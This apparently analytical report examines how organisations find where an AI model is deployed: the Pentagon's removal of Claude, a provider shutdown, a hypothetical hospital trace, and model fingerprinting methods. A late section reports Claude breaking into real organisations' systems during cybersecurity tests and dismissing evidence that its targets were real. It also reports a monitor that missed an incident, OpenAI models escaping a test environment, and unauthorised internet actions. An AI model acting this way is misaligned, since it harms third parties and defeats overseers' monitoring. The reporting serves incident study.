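Trade associations that supported Anthropic in court complained that contractors had spent weeks interpreting social media posts and shifting official statements. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) describes members with "no clear guidance" on products that contained work done with Claude's help. These groups had an interest in making the ban look costly, but their members' confusion is understandable because the department had changed the scope of the search while it was under way.

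Code that Claude has already written keeps working after the programmer loses access to Claude, and the finished program may not show which model wrote it. This may not matter much for a ban on buying from a company. But if a model were found to have inserted security faults into the code it wrote, an organisation would urgently need to find that code. An inventory of running models would not list it, so the organisation would need its programmers' records of which tools they had used for which changes.

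### Exemptions through one official

Davies alone could grant exemptions. She would consider them only for activities that directly supported national security operations, were critical to a mission and had no workable alternative, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Units seeking an exemption had to submit a risk management plan. Davies also told officials to start with the systems behind critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. Agencies used the same sort of triage for Y2K. Here too, it requires a record of which mission each model supports.

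As a side effect, the process gave any unit that could not manage without Claude a reason to say where it was using it. Each request would give Davies's office the name of a system, its owner and an explanation of why nobody could replace the model. Davies could also compare requests from across the department, which separate offices might not have done.

Requests for exemptions would reveal the most important deployments but few of the others. A contractor with a forgotten chatbot in its help desk would gain nothing by reporting it, and might have to pay for a replacement or answer questions about earlier reports. If the department wanted to list those deployments too, it would have done better to promise not to penalize late reports.

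### When Claude left the classified systems

Accounts of the department's progress did not always describe the same thing. On 20 March, Colonel Arlon Smith said that the Marine Corps would not be using Claude as part of Maven, according to *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026). *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that on 8 June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude across its classified systems.

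Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, gave reporters the most specific account on 10 September. He estimated that "about 90%" had moved to other models. He said Maven and Palantir's other work had moved "months ago" and the rest would move by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, understood him to mean classified systems.

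On 5 October the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to the Korean news site iNews24. The department had planned to finish by the end of August but took about two months longer because Claude was in several systems. The two months must be approximate, since the BBC's report came only five weeks after the end of August. On 11 October Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in a television interview that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

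These accounts agree that the department had replaced Claude by early October, but they don't show when the last part of Maven stopped using it. If Maven moved "months" before 10 September, and the department was still testing replacements in June, the change probably came in early summer. But Maven is a platform with many users, and Sankar said that people who build applications on it choose their own models. Palantir could have finished connecting the new models while some applications still called Claude. The Marine Corps could also have stopped using Claude in March while other services kept using it.

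Michael's 90% is hard to interpret for a similar reason. It could refer to systems, users or the amount of work. Suppose the department has ten classified systems, and one of them does half of all the work. If only the other nine have stopped using Claude, the move is 90% complete by number of systems but 50% complete by amount of work. The figure also leaves out any system missing from the department's list.

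Both men had reasons to make the change sound easy. Michael was defending the ban, and Palantir sells a platform that lets customers switch between models. They may still be right, but interviews can't settle the matter for Maven. An auditor would want the platforms' logs, which should record when each application last called a Claude model and could settle it if they are complete.

Michael's estimate did not cover contractors, and there seems to be no public figure for how many of them found Claude in their products. It also did not cover officials' use of Claude at home. One official with access to the department's own AI platform told Vincent that they paid for a personal Claude account and did in 20 minutes at home what would take four hours on government systems. It isn't clear what kind of work the official meant. Still, the ban had made the home account more attractive by removing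 Claude from the office, and a search of the department's networks would not have found that account.

### Why the removal took seven months

The department may have been slow because it didn't know where Claude was being used, it had nothing to replace it with, or nobody was sure what the law required. The evidence is strongest for the lack of a replacement, at least on classified systems.

In March, Anthropic was the only AI company whose models were running on those systems, according to CBS News. That must have made Claude fairly easy to locate, because almost any system there that used an AI company's language model was using Claude. It also meant that no other company's model was ready to take over. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, expected it to take more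 than a month even to begin moving away from the products in use in the war with Iran. Stanley knew which operations depended on Claude but was waiting for another model to replace it.

Scientific American reported that a new model had to pass security reviews before it could go on a classified system, and that technicians had to remove each connection to Claude separately. One interviewee said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". The military kept using Claude in Maven in the meantime, according to McNamee's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

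When a model is replaced, somebody has to test each workflow with the new one. A prompt that makes one model produce a short list of facts may make another produce three paragraphs, and a program written to read a list may then fail. Jeans and Stone of Reuters learned from two people familiar with Maven that it used many prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's Claude Code. An inventory that recorded only the model's name and location would not show how much testing a replacement would require.

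The Journal reported that the aircraft maker Lockheed Martin expected little disruption because it did not depend on any single supplier of language models. This fits the same explanation, although Lockheed gave its view right after the designation, before it could have checked with all its suppliers how many of the products it bought contained Claude.

Difficulty finding Claude is a plausible cause of delay for contractors, but the evidence is mostly predictions. Turner spoke only five days after the first memo, and Breaking Defense explained why the inventory could be hard but didn't report how any contractor did. The BBC's explanation, that Claude was in several systems, could mean that people struggled to find it or that they had found it and needed time to replace it in each one. Measuring the difficulty would require an outside check of a sample of contractors to count the uses their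 reports had missed.

Legal uncertainty probably had a smaller effect, at least on the official timetable. On 26 March the district court suspended one of the two designations while the case continued. Davies issued her second memo a week later and left out the earlier statement that Anthropic was an unacceptable supply chain risk. She gave no reason for the change, but the timing suggests that lawyers asked for it. The new memo moved the deadline by 27 days. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation, which left the ban on defence contracts in force, according to MeriTalk.

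The lawsuits may have slowed contractors more than they slowed the department. A company that expected Anthropic to win had a reason to wait before paying to rebuild its products. The California ruling came five days before the laboratory's deadline, and the Washington ruling four days before the department's. Removing Claude irreversibly was also risky, since a court might have let the contractor keep using it. A contractor could limit that risk by keeping a dated record of every change, which would also help if it later had to prove compliance.

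Passing orders from one office to the next also took 98 days in the Air Force's case. This delay is better documented than any difficulty in finding Claude. Institutions would presumably respond faster to a faulty model than they did to a contract dispute, but an institution that needs seven weeks to forward a memo cannot rely on an inventory to make it respond quickly.

The department has since tried to avoid depending on one company again. Michael called its reliance on a single model a mistake, and Sankar listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron, among those now in use. Sankar also said that Palantir had worked hard to let customers swap models safely (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir CTO says he doesn't regret working with Anthropic*). This should make the next replacement much faster. Finding where a model is used may be harder next time, because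 officials will no longer be able to assume that a classified system with a language model uses Claude. If users can change models whenever they like, a manually updated inventory will soon be wrong, so the platform itself will have to record which model each application calls.

### The shutdown in June

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic disabled both for all customers within hours and restored them on 1 July. It could do this without knowing which products contained the models, because a program has to send a request to the provider each time it uses a hosted model. If the provider stops answering, the model stops working even in products whose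 users have never heard of it.

This was far quicker than the Pentagon's removal, but also much easier. The two models had been public for only three days, so most customers could presumably go back to whatever they had used the week before, whereas defence agencies had been building Claude into their work for about two years. Customers' experience in June is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a provider suddenly withdrew a model that hospitals had relied on for a year.

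A shutdown can also help customers learn which of their programs depended on a model, by causing those programs to fail. Engineers sometimes switch off an old server for the same purpose and wait to see who complains, which they call a scream test. This method needs no cooperation from suppliers and can reveal deployments that nobody would have thought to report.

The test has gaps, however. Some products automatically switch to another model when the first doesn't respond, so their users may notice nothing. Other programs run too rarely to be sure of failing during a shutdown. The June shutdown lasted 19 days, so a program that runs once every 30 days had about a 63% chance of running during it. If a supplier's product did fail, a hospital using it would know that something was wrong, but only the supplier could tell it that a missing model was the cause.

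A provider could learn much of this with less disruption by refusing requests for an hour at an announced time. It would have to do this more than once, because a program that runs briefly once a day has only about a 4% chance of falling within any given hour if the provider does not know when it runs. Customers could run the same test by blocking the model on their own systems, though this would not block the models inside their suppliers' products.

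The main drawback of a shutdown is that it stops harmless and essential uses together. Suppose a hospital uses the same customer-service product in its car park office and its pharmacy, and the product starts giving dangerous advice about medicines. The hospital would want to stop the pharmacy's copy at once but could leave the car park's running. The model's provider sees only requests from the product's supplier, so it probably can't tell which department sent them. In other cases an interruption might do more harm than the fault, for instance if nurses depended on the model to sort urgent messages and had no other way to do it. The hospital can prepare for such an interruption only if it already knows where the model is used.

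A shutdown also does not correct mistakes the model has already made. The provider's logs may show which accounts called the model and when, but the hospital still needs its own dated record of deployments to work out which patients the model affected.

Some customers choose to run models where the provider cannot control them. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no access to its technology once it was running in a national security system. Anthropic presumably could not have disabled Claude Gov there as it disabled Fable 5, just as a developer cannot recall an open-weight model that someone has downloaded. The Pentagon had good reason to want this. The appeals court's majority took seriously the fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, and a hospital might have the same worry about a model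 it used in intensive care. But a customer whose provider cannot stop a model has to find and stop every copy itself, so it needs a better inventory than a customer whose provider can.

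## Finding a misbehaving model when records are incomplete

Few inventories are complete, so an organisation looking for a faulty model must also search beyond its own list. Suppose Example AI, the invented developer in the sample record above, announces on a Monday that the March version of Example Large sometimes gives adult doses when someone asks about a child. Example AI hosts the model and also lets anyone download it. A hospital must find where it uses that version, stop the dangerous uses and work out which patients the fault may have harmed.

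### The steps of a trace

The hospital first has to establish exactly which model version it is looking for. The name "Example Large" is too broad, and the identifier example-large-latest pointed to the March version only until the next release. The security team needs Example AI to list every name customers could use to call that version and the dates when each name pointed to it. The team also needs to know what kind of question triggers the fault and whether fine-tuned copies are likely to share it. It should write down some questions that have produced the fault for later use.

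It can then search the inventory, including closed entries, for all of these names. Entries marked "version unknown" stay on the list until somebody rules them out.

The hospital should ask all its suppliers at once whether any part of their products, including services they buy from others, called this version between the relevant dates. It should also ask how each supplier checked, as the Department of Homeland Security did with Kaspersky software.

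While it waits, the hospital can search its own records. Network logs show which of its computers contacted Example AI, and invoices and expense claims may reveal accounts that the IT department doesn't know about. These records won't show whether a supplier's server calls the model. Staff can also search the hospital's servers for the downloaded file by its hash, as they could for Log4j, but this finds only unaltered copies. If a supplier doesn't answer, or answers vaguely, the hospital can test the supplier's product.

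The hospital should start containing the problem before the search is finished. It can stop the riskiest uses of a suspect product while it waits for the supplier's reply. It should also save the logs and settings before anyone deletes anything, because it will need them to identify patients.

Finally, the hospital has to check that the model is gone. It can repeat the searches, rerun the test questions on each product and confirm that the charges have stopped. It should keep checking for at least a month, because some programs run only monthly. It should also make sure that no backup or fallback setting can restore the March version.

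### A hundred deployments

How much the inventory misses depends on how the model got in. Suppose the hospital has 100 deployments of the March version:

| Kind of deployment | Real number | Share recorded | Recorded | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calls | 40 | 95% | 38 | 2 |
| Suppliers' products | 30 | 60% | 18 | 12 |
| Open-weight copies | 20 | 70% | 14 | 6 |
| Staff accounts | 10 | 30% | 3 | 7 |
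| All together | 100 | 73% | 73 | 27 |

If Example AI leaves its hosted model running, the hospital can act on 73 deployments and misses the other 27. If Example AI shuts the hosted model down, as Anthropic did with two models in June, 80 deployments stop and only the 20 downloaded copies keep running. Six of those copies are not in the inventory.

A shutdown therefore makes the search much less urgent, but no smaller. The 80 deployments that stop include 21 the hospital didn't know about, and some of those may have given wrong doses for months. The hospital still has to trace all 27 to find any affected patients.

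Without a shutdown, staff should probably ask the suppliers first. If the suppliers' answers raised the recorded share of products from 60% to 90%, the hospital would find nine more deployments, whereas a perfect record of direct calls would add only two. After a shutdown, staff should search the servers first, because any copy they find there is still running. These shares are invented, and a real hospital could only estimate its own by comparing independent lists.

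### What a provider's logs can show

Example AI's logs can show which account called the March version, when, and with which key. The logs also include the questions and answers if Example AI keeps them. Providers already search such records for misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations that the company found and disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

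But for a product like Northgate's customer-service program, the records lead only to the supplier's account. A question about a child's dose suggests a clinical user but doesn't identify which one. Northgate would have to match each call to the customer whose request caused it, and the hospital would then have to match the request to a department and a patient.

Northgate could make this easier by attaching a customer code to each request. The interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic have a field for an anonymous user code, but suppliers don't have to fill it in. Providers also delete logged content after a set period, and their contracts with some business customers provide for keeping none. The provider has no logs for a downloaded copy.

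### Comparing two sources of answers

If Northgate says it uses a different model, the hospital may want to check. One way is to test whether two sources give the same range of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent 25 prompts to each source about ten times, which gave 250 answers from each. They then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, counting the positions at which the text matched. In simplified form:

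```
distance = agreement within A + agreement within B
           - 2 × agreement between A and B
```

Suppose two answers from the reference model match at 30% of positions on average, and so do two answers from the product, but one answer from each matches at only 20%. The distance is the sum of the first two rates minus twice the third, or 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.40 = 0.20. If both sources run the same model in the same way, mixed pairs should match about as often as the others, and the distance should be close to zero. To test whether chance could explain the result, a program can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and count how often the distance is at least as large.

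With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the test typically detected 77.4% of cases where someone had compressed the model or added a watermark, a hidden statistical mark in its text. It also detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even after a single pass. When Gao and colleagues compared 13 different models, the test distinguished them every time, except within Meta's Llama family, where it distinguished Llama 3 from Llama 3.1 at the same size in 76% of trials. In the summer of 2024, they checked 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published versions. Each test cost less than a dollar.

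A difference between the product's answers and those of plain Example Large wouldn't show that Northgate had described the product incorrectly, because Northgate's standing instructions change the answers too. The hospital could get more from this test by comparing the product's answers with its earlier ones. If the hospital saved 250 answers on the day it installed the product, it could repeat the prompts every month and learn whether something had changed.

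Providers also choose settings such as how random the answers are, and may add default instructions, usually without documenting either. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to distinguish these legitimate differences from *routing*, in which a service sends some requests to another model. It calculates how probable each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, corrects for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the answers that still look very unlikely.

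On 26 services that ran the model they claimed to run, the method raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of tests. When one in ten of 200 requests went to another model, the method detected the switch at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. A version of the equality test, adjusted to tolerate the same legitimate settings, never detected it.

All three exceptions involved the previous release of the same model, and in one of them the new method detected nothing either. This is a serious weakness for a hospital, which will often need to tell a faulty version from the one before it. The method also requires a copy of the claimed model, so the hospital could use it for Example Large but not for Claude.

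### Recognising a model from its answers

An equality test helps only if the hospital already suspects a particular model. Otherwise, the hospital can look for a *fingerprint*, a recognisable pattern that comes from the model's own characteristics. A watermark, by contrast, is usually added on purpose (*AdaptPrint*, 2026).

Asking a model for its name is unreliable. When Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) tried this in *LLMmap*, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4. Their program, also called LLMmap, sends eight questions and uses a trained classifier to match the answers to one of 42 model versions. They trained the classifier on each model under 75 combinations of instructions and settings, then tested it with instructions not used in training. It identified the right version 95.3% of the time with eight questions and about 90% with three.

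LLMmap's accuracy fell to 81.2% when Pasquini and colleagues left a model out of the training and only added its fingerprint to the database afterwards. This figure is the better guide to everyday use, because developers release new models faster than anyone will retrain the classifier. LLMmap did worst on Llama 3 70B, largely because it confused the model with a fine-tuned version of it. A product that answers only questions about parking permits would also give a program like LLMmap much less information than the open-ended chatbots in the experiment did.

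*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied both kinds of test to unofficial resellers of well-known models. Of 24 services from three resellers, 11 (46%) failed the LLMmap check. To measure the tests' error rates, the researchers built six services, three of which ran a different model from the one advertised. LLMmap wrongly flagged a service running the advertised model in 3% of trials and missed a substituted model in 5%. For the equality test, these rates were 4.67% and 18.67%.

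At these error rates, a hospital that tests many suppliers would wrongly flag several of them. Suppose 200 suppliers each name their model and ten name the wrong one. LLMmap would catch nine or ten of those but also flag about six suppliers that had named the right model. The equality test would catch about eight and wrongly flag about nine. A flag is therefore a reason to ask the supplier again, but a poor basis for accusing it. The real error rates could also be higher, since the experiment included only three substitutions.

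Some of the fingerprint matches may be wrong. At two resellers, the service sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet it scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics contest. A small model should have done far worse. A service that matches the advertised model but performs badly is more worrying for a hospital. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three resellers, but it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, against 84% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had cut the model's reasoning time to save money.

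A hospital that confirms which model a product contains therefore can't assume that the product behaves as the model did in testing. It should also ask the product the questions that trigger the fault. If the product gives an adult dose for a child, the hospital should stop using it, whichever model it contains.

A correct answer proves much less, because if the fault appears in 1% of answers, the hospital has a 37% chance of missing it in 100 attempts. It would need about 300 attempts to bring that chance down to 5%.

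### Finding a model's descendants

A fault in Example Large may survive in models that other people made from it. *Spanner* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026. In an earlier count cited in *modelDNA* (2026), more than 60% of the site's models had no documented parent. If that share still holds, about two million of the listed models lack one.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test for descent by comparing very short answers. They give the suspect model and its possible parent the same random prompts and count how often both choose the same next word or word fragment. They then count how often the suspect agrees with unrelated models, called controls. If the suspect agrees with Example Large on 45% of prompts and with no control on more than 30%, it probably descends from Example Large. A statistical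 test checks whether chance could explain the gap.

In tests on more than 600 models, with 3,000 prompts each, the method found 80% to 90% of the real relationships, and 90% to 95% of the relationships it reported were correct. Using more prompts helped it find weaker relationships but also made it report more false ones. Its accuracy depended heavily on the controls. With only four controls, chosen at random, 55% of the reported relationships were correct in a collection of general-purpose models, and less than 10% were correct in a more varied collection.

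Nikolić and colleagues warn that two medical models can give similar answers because their makers trained them for the same work. A hospital would therefore need other medical models as controls. The largest models in the experiment had only 4 billion parameters, so the rates may not hold for the models behind most commercial products.

In a harder experiment, *Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026) took 22 derivative models and tested which method would rank each model's true parent first among up to 19 candidates.

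| Method | What it examines | True parent ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | Written answers | 5 of 22 |
| Equality test | Repeated written answers | 14 of 22 |
| REEF | The model's internal calculations | 15 of 22 |
| BReF, the new method | Probabilities of four multiple-choice answers | 22 of 22 |

LLMmap's poor result is partly unfair, since its makers designed it to recognise a model's version rather than its parent. BReF makes small changes to each multiple-choice question and compares how the probabilities of the answers shift. It needs 13,594 questions per model and a service that reveals the probabilities of all four answers, which a finished product like Northgate's would rarely do.

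The perfect score also comes from only 22 cases. A method that was right 87% of the time would still get them all right about once in twenty attempts. Fingerprints can also do much worse on new cases. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a fingerprint, based on how services count the text in a prompt, that was perfect during development. When the researchers fixed its settings and tested it on services they had held back, it gave a result for only half of the comparisons, and among those it recognised only half of the related pairs.

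Telling which of two related models came first is even harder. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) rebuilt 25 family trees and identified the right parent 74% of the time, using probabilities and the models' fine-tuning examples. A hospital would rarely have those examples.

If the hospital has the model's file, it should compare model files instead of the models' answers. *modelDNA* counts at least ten papers from 2024 to 2026 that found signs of ancestry that survive fine-tuning, merging and compression. Its own method reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model with 7 billion parameters, so a hospital could check many copies quickly.

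*modelDNA* treats a false accusation as the worst error, which makes sense in a dispute over who copied whose model. In an emergency, the hospital should usually accept more false alarms to avoid missing a descendant of Example Large. Wrongly suspending a letter-writing program for a day does little harm, but a missed descendant could keep giving children adult doses.

### How Anthropic searched its own records

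In July 2026, Anthropic had to do a real trace, looking for a behaviour instead of a model version. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether Claude had done anything similar in cybersecurity tests, and stopped all such tests the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the findings.

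Staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had identified three incidents, involving six runs. In each, Claude had to find a secret on a fictional company's computers. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incident happened in April. Anthropic contacted the organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed anything.

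Few people tracing a misbehaving model will ever have records as good as Anthropic's, which identified the model in each run and included a transcript of what it did. Anthropic's first search still missed a case. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, staff found a set from runs with internet access that the search had overlooked. The set contained a fourth incident, from January.

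Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million (about 2%), which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The wide search found all four incidents again, which is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time. The people who designed the wide search also knew what those four looked like. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the most serious incident because Claude's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The model that reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts could have made the same mistake.

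An inventory would not have revealed the open connection, because neither Anthropic nor the company that built the tests knew about it. An entry based on the prompt would have listed no internet access. Network logs could have revealed the connection, and Anthropic conceded that both companies could have reviewed them more thoroughly. A hospital should likewise check what its agents can reach instead of copying the answer from their instructions.

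Anthropic also changed its description of the fault. In July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure, because Claude appeared to believe its targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that Claude tended to dismiss evidence that the targets were real, and took reckless actions to finish its task. After a change this large, a tracer may have to search again, because the first search may have excluded cases that now count.

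Even a perfect search of Anthropic's transcripts would not cover tests that other organisations run. On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own testing (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

### Identifiers for agents

An organisation that notices an intruder may see only an internet address and not know that an AI agent is responsible. In 2024 Alan Chan and other researchers proposed giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier, linked to information such as who made the system and its past incidents. Someone who saw an agent misbehave could then report it to the right company, and investigators could connect reports from different places.

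Companies have adopted parts of this idea. In Google's Agent2Agent protocol, published in 2025, developers list an agent's name, provider, version and skills on an "agent card". Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives agents their own entries in an organisation's directory, so an administrator can list them and switch them off. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests to websites so that a website can confirm their origin.

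These schemes identify an agent or the company behind it, but not necessarily the model it uses. An agent card can stay the same when the developer replaces the model. The hospital would still need a log linking each agent's identifier to the model version it called for each task. The schemes are also voluntary, and they help an investigation only if the systems an agent contacts record its identifier.

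### Who has to warn the hospital

The hospital can start tracing the model only after someone tells it about the fault. Most of the new laws on AI incidents require companies to notify a government office rather than the hospital.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days, or sooner if somebody has died. A hospital that discovers such an incident must inform the provider first. The provider must pass information down the supply chain in one case, when it has reason to think that its system breaks the Act's rules. It must then correct, disable or withdraw the system and tell its distributors and, where applicable, the organisations that use it. Lawmakers have postponed the rules for high-risk systems, along with the duty to register them.

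Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but that duty doesn't require them to warn the companies that build products on those models. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It doesn't require them to notify customers either.

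The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does more for users by requiring manufacturers to inform those affected when attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product, or when a severe incident has compromised its security. But this requirement may not apply when a model gives the wrong dose, because no attacker is involved and there may be no security flaw. The Act also excludes medical devices, which have their own rules.

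Example AI could therefore report its March version to every office that requires it and still not tell Northgate, and Northgate may have no legal duty to tell the hospital. To be sure of a warning, the hospital needs a contract that requires Northgate to pass on any notice about the models in its product, and Northgate needs the same promise from Example AI.
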